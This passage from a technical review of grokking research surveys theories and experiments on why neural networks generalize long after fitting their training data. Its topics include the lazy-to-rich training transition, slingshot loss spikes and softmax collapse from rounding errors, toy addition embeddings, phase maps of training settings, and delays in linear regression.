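After that, the network can fit the data only by changing direction substantially, so it has to learn features. The formula closely resembles the one in *Omnigrok*, but it doesn't require a special range of norms in which networks generalize well.

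The proof also explains why the change is sudden. For any small fraction $c$, if $\alpha$ is large enough, the network still behaves like a kernel model at time $(1-c)\ln\alpha/\lambda$, but by time $(1+c)\ln\alpha/\lambda$ it nearly meets the first-order conditions for the solution with the smallest norm. Without weight decay, Lyu and colleagues' networks also generalized eventually, but the change was gradual.

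These results cover binary classification and regression with infinitely small training steps. They require smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. In the paper's experiments, however, a ReLU network trained on addition modulo 97 also took longer to generalize with larger starting weights or less weight decay. The first-order conditions are necessary for the smallest norm but don't guarantee it. The general theorem also doesn't show that the late solution is better on new data, which depends on the task.

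Lyu and colleagues demonstrate this dependence with a linear classifier that has 100,000 inputs, only three of which matter. Each coefficient is a difference of two squared weights, $u_k^2-v_k^2$. The lazy phase produces a classifier that spreads its weight over many inputs, while the late phase produces one that uses few. The model fits its 256 training examples quickly and generalizes much later. On other data, for which the early solution is the right one, the same kind of model reaches 100% test accuracy and then falls to nearly 50%, which they call "misgrokking".

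They also trained a model to complete a 97 × 97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries. In the lazy phase, such a model fills every unseen entry with zero. Training loss was low after about 10 steps, but test loss dropped only after about a million. The team proved that, for this kind of problem, training eventually recovers the table approximately, given enough entries.

### Why fixed features fail on modular addition

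The symbols are arbitrary to an untrained network, so a scrambled addition table is as hard for it to learn as the original. A kernel chosen before training therefore has to handle every scrambled version equally well. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that with any such kernel, the expected squared error is at least half that of a model that always outputs zero, unless the training set contains at least some constant fraction of the $p^2$ pairs in the table.

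Networks that learn features can generalize from fewer pairs. The team proves that about $p^{5/3}$ pairs, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough for a two-layer network to generalize if it fits them with a large margin relative to its largest weight. They look at the largest weight because AdamW tends to limit it. As a share of the table, this number of pairs halves each time $p$ becomes eight times as large. In their experiments, the neural tangent kernel changed very little before the network fitted its training data and far more afterwards.

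The theorem establishes that a minimum fraction exists, but not whether the 30 to 50% of the table used in typical grokking experiments falls below it. The theorem also concerns squared error, which can be large even when the correct answer has the highest score. Mohamadi and colleagues leave open whether fixed kernels must also have low accuracy.

A kernel method can grok if it can change its kernel. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, used a recursive feature machine, which alternates between fitting the data and updating its kernel. The update uses the average gradient outer product, a matrix that records which input directions most affect the predictions. On modular arithmetic, this matrix develops blocks in which each row is the row above shifted by one place, with the entry pushed off one end reappearing at the other. These features appear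 after the training loss has reached zero. The method involves no neural network, so the result supports the idea that feature learning can produce grokking.

### What moves the features after the data fits

Once a network fits its training data perfectly, the gradient of the squared error is zero and can no longer change the network's features. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* describes how a very small weight decay then moves the weights along the set of perfect fits, in the direction that reduces their norm fastest.

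Reducing the norm need not affect the test loss. Suppose a network outputs $w_1w_2x$, and its only training example is $x=1$ with the answer 1. The perfect fits form the curve $w_1w_2=1$. Weight decay moves the weights along this curve from, say, $(4, 0.25)$ to $(1, 1)$, but the network computes the same function throughout, so its test loss never changes. The paper states that its theorem alone does not imply improvement on test data.

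It also claims that regression cannot grok without weight decay, which seems to contradict Kumar and colleagues' polynomial runs. The likely explanation is that their network had fitted the training data well but not perfectly when its test loss began to fall, so a small gradient could still change the features.

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, argue that weight decay itself leaves such a gradient. It pulls the outputs slightly away from the correct answers, so some error remains even when training accuracy is 100%. For a homogeneous network with a fixed kernel, the fraction of each pattern that remains unlearned is

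$$\frac{L\lambda}{\Lambda+L\lambda}$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the pattern's eigenvalue, and $\lambda$ is the weight decay, adjusted for how the loss is averaged. If $L\lambda=1$, 1% of the error remains for a pattern with an eigenvalue of 99, and 50% for one with an eigenvalue of 1. The relative error is therefore largest for the patterns that the current features represent worst. These errors can strengthen the kernel for those patterns, while weight decay weakens it. If the strengthening outweighs the weakening, test accuracy eventually rises, but too much weight decay prevents the kernel from ever becoming strong enough.

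The theory predicts a delay inversely proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay. Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 two-layer networks and 1,890 transformers on addition modulo 23, and the timing of the rise in test accuracy followed this relationship in both. But they point out that models with fixed features can show the same timing, as some linear models that grok do. The timing is therefore not evidence of feature learning.

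Their fit to the boundary between memorizing and grokking is also hard to interpret. To match the observed boundary, they adjusted the kernel's initial strength and the strength it needs for generalization, and the two values differ by only 0.03%. The fit also needed a correction factor of about 25. They do not treat these values as measurements of the kernel, so the fit tests only how the boundary depends on learning rate and weight decay.

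In a separate experiment, the team tested the role of features more directly by training 40 pairs of networks on addition modulo 97. The two networks in each pair started with the same weights and used the same data, but for the first 3,000 steps, one was also penalized for having a kernel unlike that of an already trained network. The penalized networks reached 50% test accuracy after about 13,500 steps on average, compared with 20,200 for the others. Better features early in training therefore shortened the delay, even though the penalty ended long before test accuracy rose. Because these features came from a network already trained on the task, the experiment does not show how a network finds them unaided.

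### Exceptions and the choice of features

Kumar and colleagues' transformer grokked without a long lazy phase. Weight decay soon made its loss depart from that of its linear approximation. They conclude that the move from lazy to rich training is sufficient for a delay but not necessary. Changing the output scale still controlled the delay, so the scale may affect how quickly useful features form even when the network is not strictly lazy.

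A network can also leave the lazy regime without generalizing. According to Pracher and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that the kernels of image classifiers changed substantially before the late improvement in test accuracy. That improvement coincided more closely with changes in how the networks arranged the images internally. A changing kernel shows that a network is learning features, but those features may not yet be useful.

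The theories also explain less about which features a network will learn than about when it will learn them. Mohamadi and colleagues built a wave-based solution by hand to prove that a network with small weights can add. In their experience, gradient descent did not seem to find Gromov's particular solution. Pracher and colleagues take the waves from the known structure of modular addition and study how one wave grows. They also assume, without proof, that the remaining error strengthens the kernel for that wave.

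*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2026) more directly addresses how features form. According to Pracher and colleagues, it divides training into a lazy stage, a stage in which features develop independently, and a stage in which they interact, and it derives how feature emergence and generalization scale. The separation matters for modular addition, where a network needs several different waves.

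## Grokking without weight decay: loss spikes and rounding errors

Kumar and colleagues' polynomial networks grokked without weight decay, but with squared error as the loss. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for modular arithmetic, the published results conflict. Power and colleagues' best-known run grokked division with Adam and no weight decay, but Nanda and colleagues' transformers did not grok addition without weight decay or dropout. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026), networks learning addition from 20% of the table also did not generalize when weight decay was too weak.

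The division network was trained on more of its table and for far longer than the transformer in Nanda and colleagues' standard run, which may explain part of the difference. But extra steps only help if something keeps changing the network, and it isn't obvious what would do that once the training loss is almost zero and there is no weight decay.

### The slingshot cycle

In *The Slingshot Mechanism* (2022), Thilak, Littwin and colleagues at Apple repeated the division run, still without weight decay, and saw a similar delay. The training loss spiked repeatedly between memorization and generalization.

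Each spike is part of a cycle that the team named the slingshot. The cycle starts after the network has learned to classify every training example correctly. Larger logits still reduce the cross-entropy loss, so the last layer's weight norm grows rapidly, while the features that feed into that layer hardly change. Then the network suddenly misclassifies some training examples, and the loss spikes. The features now change quickly and the last layer's norm levels off. The loss falls again, the norm eventually starts growing again, and the cycle repeats.

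The team suspected that the norm grows until the loss surface is too sharply curved for Adam's steps. Adam divides each step by the typical gradient size plus a small constant, $\epsilon$, which prevents division by zero. In a simplified version of Adam on a bowl-shaped loss, training is sure to converge if the curvature is below $2\epsilon/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $\eta=0.001$ and the standard $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, that limit is 0.00002, compared with 2,000 for plain gradient descent at the same learning rate. The measured curvature did peak around the spikes, but the team acknowledged having no satisfactory theory of the cycle.

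Slingshots were common. They appeared on all 18 arithmetic datasets in one set of runs, and also on synthetic data and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. Transformers, convolutional networks, plain MLPs and deep networks with no nonlinearity all produced them. Slingshots depended more on the optimizer. They occurred with Adam, AdamW and RMSProp, which also divides by the recent size of the gradient, but not with Adagrad or gradient descent. On division, gradient descent with momentum neither produced a slingshot nor generalized in 1.5 million steps at any of three learning rates.

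### Do the spikes cause generalization?

Thilak and colleagues found that, without explicit regularization, grokking happened "almost exclusively" at the onset of slingshots. Their main evidence comes from varying $\epsilon$. Smaller values produced more slingshots and earlier generalization. At $\epsilon=10^{-5}$ there were no slingshots, and the network had not generalized after 500,000 steps.

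This is still a correlation, because raising $\epsilon$ not only prevents spikes but also shrinks Adam's steps when gradients are small. For a weight with a steady gradient of $10^{-8}$, Adam takes half its normal step at $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, but only a thousandth of it at $\epsilon=10^{-5}$. The network may have failed to generalize because its weights had almost stopped changing. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues later saw learning stop in some of their runs when $\epsilon$ was large (*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, 2025).

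Thilak and colleagues also reached similar test accuracy on division without a clear slingshot cycle, either by adding weight decay or by fixing the length of the last layer's weights and inputs. Generalization therefore does not require slingshots, and the team thought limiting weight growth might be what matters. On CIFAR-10, the best test accuracy usually came after slingshots began, but with some settings it came before.

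Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, looked for signs of later grokking in much earlier oscillations of the training loss. They trained two-layer transformers with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. For each run, they removed the smooth trend from the loss over the first 400 steps and measured the energy of the remaining oscillations. A map of this energy across the settings resembled a map of test accuracy after 10,000 steps. A reliable version of this test would let researchers stop runs that won't generalize after 4% of the training.

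But the resemblance between the maps is weak evidence that the early wobble contributes to later generalization, because learning rate and weight decay affect both. High learning rates also increased the wobble without reliably leading to generalization. Notsawo and colleagues counted every run that generalized as grokking, so at best their measure predicts whether a network will generalize, not whether it will do so after a long delay.

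### How rounding removes a gradient

Prieto and colleagues, at Imperial College London, found that rounding errors can prevent grokking without weight decay. Most neural networks use 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. A 32-bit number can be as small as $10^{-38}$, but adding anything smaller than about $6\times10^{-8}$ to 1 gives exactly 1.

The softmax involves an addition of this kind. To avoid enormous exponentials, programs first subtract the largest logit from all the others. If the correct answer $t$ has the largest logit, it then contributes $e^0=1$ to the sum, and the wrong answers together contribute $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the correct answer's lead over all of them combined:

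$$m=z_t-\ln\sum_{j\neq t}e^{z_j}$$

The loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, and its gradient for the correct logit is $\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}-1$.

*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers, where the correct one has a logit of 9 and the two wrong ones have logits of −9. If the softmax sum is scaled so that the correct answer contributes 1, the wrong answers together contribute $2e^{-18}$, or about 0.00000003, which is a lead of 17.3. The sum should be 1.00000003, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to 1. The program therefore computes a loss of $\ln 1=0$ and a gradient of $1-1=0$ for the correct logit.

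More precise numbers postpone the problem:

| Number format | Lead at which the correct logit's gradient becomes zero |
|---|---|
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 5.5 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 |
| 64-bit | 36.7 |

Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. The wrong logits keep their gradients, because the program stores each of those gradients as a separate small number instead of adding it to 1. In the example, each wrong logit still has a gradient of about $1.5\times10^{-8}$. To test whether losing only the correct logit's gradient could stop learning, the team removed that gradient from a network that was in the middle of generalizing. Its test accuracy stopped improving.

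They then trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113, without weight decay, and counted how many training examples had collapsed. With larger training sets, test accuracy began to rise but stalled when collapse set in, which happened earlier with 32-bit than with 64-bit numbers. With 40% of the addition table, collapse came before test accuracy improved, and the networks did not grok even with 64-bit numbers. This suggests why unregularized networks need more data. A small training set is easier to memorize, so the correct logits outgrow the others sooner. The team saw the same stalling with gradient descent, using a learning rate that grew as the gradient shrank, so collapse doesn't depend on Adam.

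Collapse also affects one of the *Omnigrok* experiments. When Prieto and colleagues trained a network on 200 handwritten digits with its starting weights enlarged 100 times, nearly every training example collapsed, and without weight decay the network stopped improving. With weight decay, the share of collapsed examples fell and test accuracy rose late in training. In this experiment, weight decay helped at least partly by keeping the logits within a range that the computer could handle.

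### Why the logits keep growing

Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can lower the loss by scaling up all its logits by the same factor. Suppose the logits are 3, 1 and 0, and the first answer is correct. Doubling them to 6, 2 and 0 reduces the loss from 0.170 to 0.021 without changing the network's answer. On a test example with the same logits where the second answer is correct, doubling raises the loss from 2.17 to 4.02.

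Prieto and colleagues call this naive loss minimization. In a homogeneous network, scaling up all the weights scales up all the logits, so the network can do this just by lengthening its weights in their current direction. Their networks largely did so after memorization. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the updates and the weights reached about 0.9, where 1 would mean pure scaling. The rest of each update can still change the network's answers, but it shrinks with the gradient as the loss approaches zero.

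### Two remedies

The first remedy, StableMax, replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

$$s(x)=\begin{cases}x+1 & \text{if } x\ge 0\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{1-x} & \text{if } x<0\end{cases}$$

The logits 9, −9 and −9 become 10, 0.1 and 0.1, so the correct answer has a probability of 98% instead of 99.999997%. Rounding would erase the wrong answers in this example only if the logits reached roughly 5,800 and −5,800.

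With StableMax and no weight decay, networks grokked on three standard tasks, including addition modulo 113 when trained on 40% of the table, where networks using the ordinary softmax had stayed at chance level. Their weight norms rose substantially as they generalized, further evidence that the norm does not have to fall. The output weights of the addition networks also consisted mainly of a few waves, as in Nanda and colleagues' transformer, though Prieto and colleagues describe this check as superficial.

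The second remedy, ⊥Grad ("ortho-grad"), removes the scaling direction from the gradient $g$ before each step:

$$g_\perp=g-\frac{\theta\cdot g}{\theta\cdot\theta}\,\theta$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights. If the weights are $(3,4)$ and the gradient is $(-2,-1)$, ⊥Grad removes the part of the gradient parallel to the weights, $(-1.2,-1.6)$, and keeps the perpendicular part, $(-0.8,0.6)$. On subtraction modulo 113, a transformer trained with ⊥Grad reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without overfitting first. On addition, ⊥Grad also beat the best weight decay setting the team tried, and it has no setting of its own to tune.

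The team designed both methods mainly to test its explanation, and neither is a general improvement on standard training. StableMax lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from 69.3% to 65.9%, and hurt performance more in a small language model. ⊥Grad mostly came close to the standard results, and raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, a photograph dataset with 100 categories, from 60.0% to 62.7%.

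### Explaining the delay

Softmax collapse explains why a network might never generalize, but not why it generalizes late, because the delay remains when StableMax prevents collapse. The explanation of the delay therefore rests on naive loss minimization and the success of ⊥Grad.

That case is incomplete. In plain gradient descent, a step at right angles to the weights barely changes their length, so ⊥Grad also prevents the drop in effective learning rate that growing weights would cause. Lyle and colleagues found that this rate strongly affects when networks generalize, and the ⊥Grad results don't separate the two effects. Prieto and colleagues list the effective learning rate as a subject for further work. They also don't explain why the rest of the gradient should lead to the rule rather than to another way of memorizing.

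Squared error gives each output a fixed target, so a network cannot keep lowering the loss by scaling up its outputs. Prieto and colleagues use this to explain why shallow networks such as Kumar and colleagues' can grok on squared error without regularization. But those networks still generalized late, so something other than naive loss minimization must have delayed them, possibly the slow learning of features.

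The delay before generalization also depends on how the inputs are encoded. Prieto and colleagues usually gave each number its own input, which makes individual pairs easy to memorize. When they instead encoded each number as a random string of 14 bits, training and test accuracy rose together without regularization. The delay on modular addition thus depends on how easily the network can memorize the examples, as well as on what happens after memorization.

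### Where the spikes come from

Prieto and colleagues left open whether softmax collapse causes slingshots. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026; not the *Omnigrok* team) argue in *Grokking or Glitching?* that it does. They kept the network in 32-bit numbers and computed only the loss in 64-bit, and the spikes disappeared. If the curvature of the loss surface were the cause, the spikes should have survived. In a narrow network that oscillated both early and late in training, 64-bit numbers removed only the late spikes. The early oscillations that Notsawo and colleagues measured may therefore have a different cause from slingshots.

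Their explanation starts from exact arithmetic, where the gradients of all the logits for one example sum to zero, so training pushes the correct logit up exactly as hard as it pushes the wrong ones down. After collapse, only the downward push remains. It moves the average of the last layer's weight rows away from the average feature vector, which moves the features away from those weights. Each drift strengthens the other, and Liu and colleagues prove that both grow exponentially under assumptions about how the features are arranged.

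Eventually the drift distorts the features so much that some examples' leads fall back below the rounding threshold, and the gradient of the correct logit suddenly returns. Adam's estimate of the typical gradient is tiny by then, so it takes far too large a step. The team calculated that Adam would move a weight by about 0.0004 when the gradient jumped from $3\times10^{-9}$ to $1.2\times10^{-7}$. The measured updates at a spike clustered near 0.0004 and −0.0004, around 40 times the usual size just before the spike.

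The team also removed the spikes by subtracting the average gradient from each logit's gradient, which makes the gradients sum to zero again. The spikes occurred in all 20 CIFAR-10 runs across four network designs, but not in a fifth design, ResNet18, apparently because its remaining gradients shrank too quickly for the drift to build up.

These experiments give stronger evidence about what triggers the spikes than about how the spikes affect generalization. On modular division, test accuracy rose in jumps, one at each spike, and reached 100% after 500,000 training steps. Liu and colleagues conjecture that a spike moves the network away from its current solution and lets training resume from a better point.

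Precision may also help explain the conflict between the earliest results. According to Barron and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues computed their loss in 64-bit numbers. If they also did so in their unregularized runs, those networks would have had no slingshots to move their weights. But the experiments also differed in data and training length, so the conflict cannot be attributed to precision alone.

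### An exact fix

Barron and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, fixed the rounding error without changing the loss. They rewrote the gradient of the correct logit in an equivalent form:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}-1=-\frac{e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}}$$

The right side does not subtract two nearly equal numbers, as the left side does, so the small number in its numerator is preserved even when the denominator rounds to 1. The corrected loss eliminated slingshots in their experiments, which supports Liu and colleagues' account of the trigger.

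The spikes can lower test accuracy. On addition modulo 31 with a weight decay of 1, networks trained with the standard 32-bit loss spiked repeatedly and ended at an average of 94% test accuracy. With the corrected loss, they generalized faster and reached 100%. On $a^2+b^2$ modulo 97 without weight decay, a single spike cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%.

These results appear to contradict the helpful spikes that Thilak and colleagues saw. Barron and colleagues attribute the difference to layer normalization before the output layer. With this normalization, larger weights in the earlier layers don't change the logits but reduce the effective learning rate. Each spike enlarges those weights, so it acts as a cut in the learning rate, which can help training settle. This explanation is plausible, but their grokking experiments did not test this normalization without weight decay.

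They also found why Adam's standard settings cause loss spikes even with weight decay. The correct answer's lead stops growing at about $\ln(1/\epsilon)$, where Adam's shrinking steps balance the decay. For $\epsilon=10^{-8}$ this limit is 18.4, slightly above the 32-bit threshold of 16.6, so networks reach the threshold just before they would have settled. For $\epsilon=10^{-7}$ the limit is 16.1, below the threshold, and the standard loss settles without spikes. Without weight decay, nothing balances Adam's steps, and the lead keeps growing.

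Barron and colleagues also retested StableMax. On addition modulo 31, it reached about 97% test accuracy, slightly less than the corrected loss, and the leads grew into the thousands. Those networks were trained with weight decay, so the comparison doesn't test Prieto and colleagues' main claim that rounding is what stops unregularized networks from generalizing. The runs on $a^2+b^2$ without weight decay come closer to testing it. With the corrected loss, test accuracy kept rising past the point where the standard loss had spiked, from 61% to 85%.

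## Models simple enough to solve: toy addition and linear regression

Some researchers study models so simple that they can calculate when a model will generalize instead of only measuring it. These models avoid complications such as loss spikes and rounding errors, which depend on the optimizer and the number format. The two main examples are a toy network that learns to add by arranging numbers on a line, and linear regression, which has no hidden layers and learns no features.

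### Equal sums form parallelograms

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, built the toy network. Three of them later wrote *Omnigrok*. The network gives each number a trainable embedding, adds the embeddings of the two inputs and passes the total to a decoder, a small MLP that produces the answer:

$$(a,b)\mapsto \text{Dec}(\mathbf{E}_a+\mathbf{E}_b)$$

The main task is adding two whole numbers from 0 to 9, without wrapping round. Because 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 count as the same example, there are 55 examples.

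The decoder receives only the total of the two embeddings. Suppose the training set contains 6 + 8 and 5 + 9, which both equal 14. A decoder that fits the training data has to give the same output for both totals. If it also gives different outputs for different totals, which the theory assumes, then the two totals must be equal:

$$\mathbf{E}_6+\mathbf{E}_8=\mathbf{E}_5+\mathbf{E}_9$$

Four points that satisfy this equation are the corners of a parallelogram. If the embeddings already form this parallelogram and the training set contains 6 + 8 but not 5 + 9, the decoder receives the same total for both sums and answers the unseen one correctly.

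A network can form such a parallelogram without training on either sum, because other sums imply it. With the numbers 0 to 5, for example, 0 + 4 = 1 + 3 means that the step from 0 to 3 in embedding space must equal the step from 1 to 4. Since 1 + 5 = 2 + 4, both must also equal the step from 2 to 5. The embeddings of 0 and 5 therefore have the same sum as those of 2 and 3. Including 0 + 2 = 1 + 1 and 2 + 4 = 3 + 3 forces all six embeddings onto an evenly spaced line. Seven of the 21 possible sums are enough for this (the paper says eight, but counts 2 + 4 twice). The decoder still needs an example of every answer, and these seven sums cover only 2, 4 and 6.

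Liu and colleagues scored how orderly the embeddings are by calculating the share of all possible parallelograms that the embeddings form, within a small tolerance. This representation quality index is 1 for numbers evenly spaced on a line and almost always 0 for random embeddings. They also predicted accuracy from the embeddings alone, counting a test sum as correct if it formed a parallelogram with a training sum. With one-dimensional embeddings, the predictions closely matched the accuracy of trained networks.

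The index is too strict in higher dimensions, where a decoder can use one orderly dimension even if the others are disordered. When the team tried a similar method on the six ways of rearranging three objects, accuracy was higher than predicted, so those networks must also have generalized in another way.

### How much data fixes the line

To calculate how the embeddings move, the team replaced the real training loss with an effective loss that ignores the decoder:

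$$\ell_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{Z_0}\,\underset{(i,j,m,n)}{\text{average}}\;|\mathbf{E}_i+\mathbf{E}_j-\mathbf{E}_m-\mathbf{E}_n|^2,\qquad Z_0=\sum_k|\mathbf{E}_k|^2$$

The average covers all cases where $i+j=m+n$ and both sums are in the training set. Dividing by $Z_0$ ensures that shrinking all the embeddings to zero doesn't lower the loss.

Under this loss, the arrangement of the embeddings splits into independent patterns, each of which shrinks as $e^{-\lambda_i t}$. Two patterns never shrink because they only shift or stretch the whole line, which keeps its order. The third-smallest rate, $\lambda_3$, therefore determines how long the embeddings take to become orderly. The pattern with this rate shrinks by a factor of $e$ about every $1/(\eta\lambda_3)$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate of the embeddings. If $\lambda_3$ is zero, the training sums do not determine the line, so training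 does not push the embeddings toward it.

For the numbers 0 to 9, the chance that a random training set fixes the line rises sharply at a data fraction of about 0.4, or 22 of the 55 sums. In trained networks, the number of steps needed to reach a quality index of 0.95 also changed sharply around this fraction. With more data, $\lambda_3$ increases on average, so the calculated time falls, matching the trend Power and colleagues had observed. The critical dataset size here depends on which equations the data contain, while the one in the circuit-efficiency theory depends on the norms of two circuits.

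The 0.4 figure is specific to this small table. The number of embeddings grows in proportion to $p$, but the number of sums grows with $p^2$, so a smaller share of the sums should be enough to determine the line in a larger table.

Because the theory leaves out the decoder, it predicts the trend in training times but not their exact values. It also assumes that the decoder treats only equal totals as equivalent, but a decoder can treat different points as equivalent too, as the pizza networks do with points in the same slice. A more basic limitation is that the grokking delay depends on both how soon the network memorizes and how long it takes to become orderly, and the theory describes only the second.

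Power and colleagues had plotted only finished networks, but Liu and colleagues also followed a transformer as it learned addition modulo 53. They saw no structure in its embeddings while it was memorizing, but found a circle when validation accuracy became perfect. Their plots showed only the directions in which the embeddings varied most, so a weaker circle could have formed earlier without showing up. This would fit the gradual growth that Nanda and colleagues measured.

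### Four phases of learning

To find out when generalization is delayed, the team trained networks with many different settings and sorted the runs into four phases:

| Phase | Training accuracy passes 90% within 100,000 steps | Validation accuracy passes 90% within 100,000 steps | Steps between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 or more |
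| Memorization | Yes | No | – |
| Confusion | No | No | – |

The limits matter. Power and colleagues' division run would count as memorization here, because its test accuracy only began to rise around step 100,000.

In the first map, the team separately varied the learning rates of the toy network's embeddings and decoder from 0.00001 to 0.01. A fast decoder with slow embeddings memorized, because it could fit the disorderly embeddings before they changed. A very slow decoder with fast embeddings generalized, but late. Comprehension required embeddings that learned moderately faster than the decoder.

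Liu and colleagues made three more maps, covering two versions of addition and the rearrangements of three objects. They fixed the embeddings' learning rate at 0.001 and varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay. When the decoder's learning rate was high, the model memorized under weak weight decay and failed to fit the training data under strong weight decay. On all three maps, grokking lay between comprehension and memorization. They conclude that grokking seems to result from badly tuned settings. Starting with smaller embeddings and using larger batches favoured comprehension, while weight decay on the embeddings made little difference.

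The order was similar for handwritten digits, in a set-up like *Omnigrok*'s with a lower validation threshold of 60%. As weight decay and the last layer's learning rate fell, the outcome changed from confusion to comprehension, then to grokking, and finally to memorization. Below a certain number of training images, the time to generalize also rose rapidly.

### Where the boundaries move

Manir and Rupa tested weight decay in larger networks learning addition modulo 97. They trained MLPs with four hidden layers using gradient descent with momentum:

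| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | Memorized only |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,000 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,000 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | Did not fit the training data |

In Liu and colleagues' terms, these networks went from memorization to grokking and then straight to confusion as weight decay increased. Any region of comprehension would lie within the last doubling of weight decay.

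Manir and Rupa's transformers, trained with AdamW, were not limited to this narrow range, although they describe it as a general feature of grokking. None of the transformers grokked at a weight decay of 0.01, but all did at every value tested from 0.1 to 5. In Truong and colleagues' experiments, a weight decay of 5 prevented grokking completely, so the value at which grokking fails depends on other details of the set-up.

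The same study reports that depth has an uneven effect. MLPs with two hidden layers grokked in four of five runs, and those with four layers in none. Eight-layer MLPs, which had added connections to stabilize training, grokked in three of five. But Manir and Rupa say elsewhere that weight decay at these settings kept the four-layer networks from memorizing at all. When they used wider four-layer networks, weaker weight decay and a higher learning rate, all five runs grokked. The failure at four layers is therefore a case of confusion and provides little evidence about the effect of depth itself.

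### A phase transition in the physicist's sense

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, use "phase" more strictly. In a first-order transition, such as vapour turning into water, two distinct states coexist during the change. Rubin and colleagues argue that the neurons of a grokking network behave this way.

"Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks" studies two networks trained with added noise until the probability distribution of their weights stops changing. One is Gromov's network for modular addition. The other learns a function with a linear and a cubic part, both depending on a single direction in the input. For this second network, the paper calculates how likely each neuron is to have a given overlap with that direction.

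With little data, the most likely overlap is zero, and the neurons vary randomly around it. At a critical amount of data, overlaps near 1 and −1 become as likely as overlaps near zero. Some neurons then specialize by taking these values, while others stay near zero. The neurons do not all change together, because the remaining error drives the change and each neuron that specializes reduces that error. With still more data, all of them specialize.

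A single quantity determines when this happens in the cubic task:

$$u=\frac{n^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4 dN}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $d$ the number of inputs, $N$ the number of neurons, $\sigma^2$ the noise level and $\sigma_a^2$ the scale of the output weights. For one strength of the cubic part, the transition occurs at $u\approx30.2$. Doubling the number of training examples quadruples $u$, and doubling the number of neurons halves it.

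This transition happens as the amount of data, the noise or the width changes, not during training, so it doesn't explain a delay within one run. The calculation also uses an approximation that removes the gap between training and test performance, although the gap appears in the team's simulations with finite datasets. The theory is more useful for explaining why features can appear suddenly when conditions change gradually.

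### Linear regression and differing convergence rates

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, showed that even linear regression can have a grokking delay. As in *Omnigrok*'s first experiment, a student model learns to imitate a teacher, but here both models just multiply each of $d$ inputs by a weight and add the results. The inputs are independent random numbers with a variance of 1, and the student trains on $N$ examples.

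A finite sample is never perfectly even, so the training inputs vary more in some directions than in others. The eigenvalue $\nu$ of a direction is the variance of the training inputs along it. If $D_i$ is the student's error in direction $i$, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{train}}=\sum_i\nu_iD_i^2,\qquad L_{\text{test}}=\sum_iD_i^2$$

The training loss weights the error in each direction $i$ by its eigenvalue $\nu_i$, while the test loss weights all directions equally. Gradient descent minimizes the training loss, so it reduces the error in direction $i$ at a rate of $\nu_i$. With a starting error of 1, that direction contributes $\nu_i e^{-2\nu_i t}$ to the training loss and $e^{-2\nu_i t}$ to the test loss, where $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by twice the learning rate.

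With $d/N=0.9$, the smallest eigenvalue is $(1-\sqrt{0.9})^2$, or about 0.0026. In that direction, the training loss starts at 0.0026, already below 0.01. The test loss starts at 1 and doesn't fall to 0.01 until about $t=870$, or around 44,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. In a direction with an eigenvalue of 1, both losses reach 0.01 after about 115 steps. The delay arises because errors that barely affect the training loss can make up much of the test loss, and training corrects them last.

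Regression has no right or wrong answers, so Levi and colleagues count a prediction as correct if its squared error is below a threshold $\varepsilon$. Accuracy reaches 95% when the loss falls to $\varepsilon/4$. For small thresholds, the number of steps between 95% training accuracy and 95% test accuracy is approximately

$$\frac{\ln\frac{1}{1-\sqrt{d/N}}}{2\eta\,(1-\sqrt{d/N})^2}$$

At a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.01, this gives about 40 steps when $d/N$ is 0.1, 720 when it is 0.5 and 56,000 when it is 0.9. The delay becomes infinite as the number of examples falls to the number of inputs. With fewer examples than inputs, some eigenvalues are zero, and without weight decay the student never corrects its errors in the corresponding directions, so a third of the starting test loss remains at $d/N=1.5$.

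The loss falls smoothly, and accuracy jumps when the loss crosses a threshold that the experimenter chose. Nothing special happens in the model at that point. Levi and colleagues call the resulting grokking an artifact of how they define accuracy, so it is debatable whether it should count as grokking.

### Classifiers near the edge of separability

The same three researchers, Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai, later found a delay in logistic regression, a linear model that chooses between two classes, where accuracy needs no such threshold (*Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, 2024). They used two groups of points that lie far apart along one axis and have random noise in $d$ other directions. The model should use that axis and ignore the noise.

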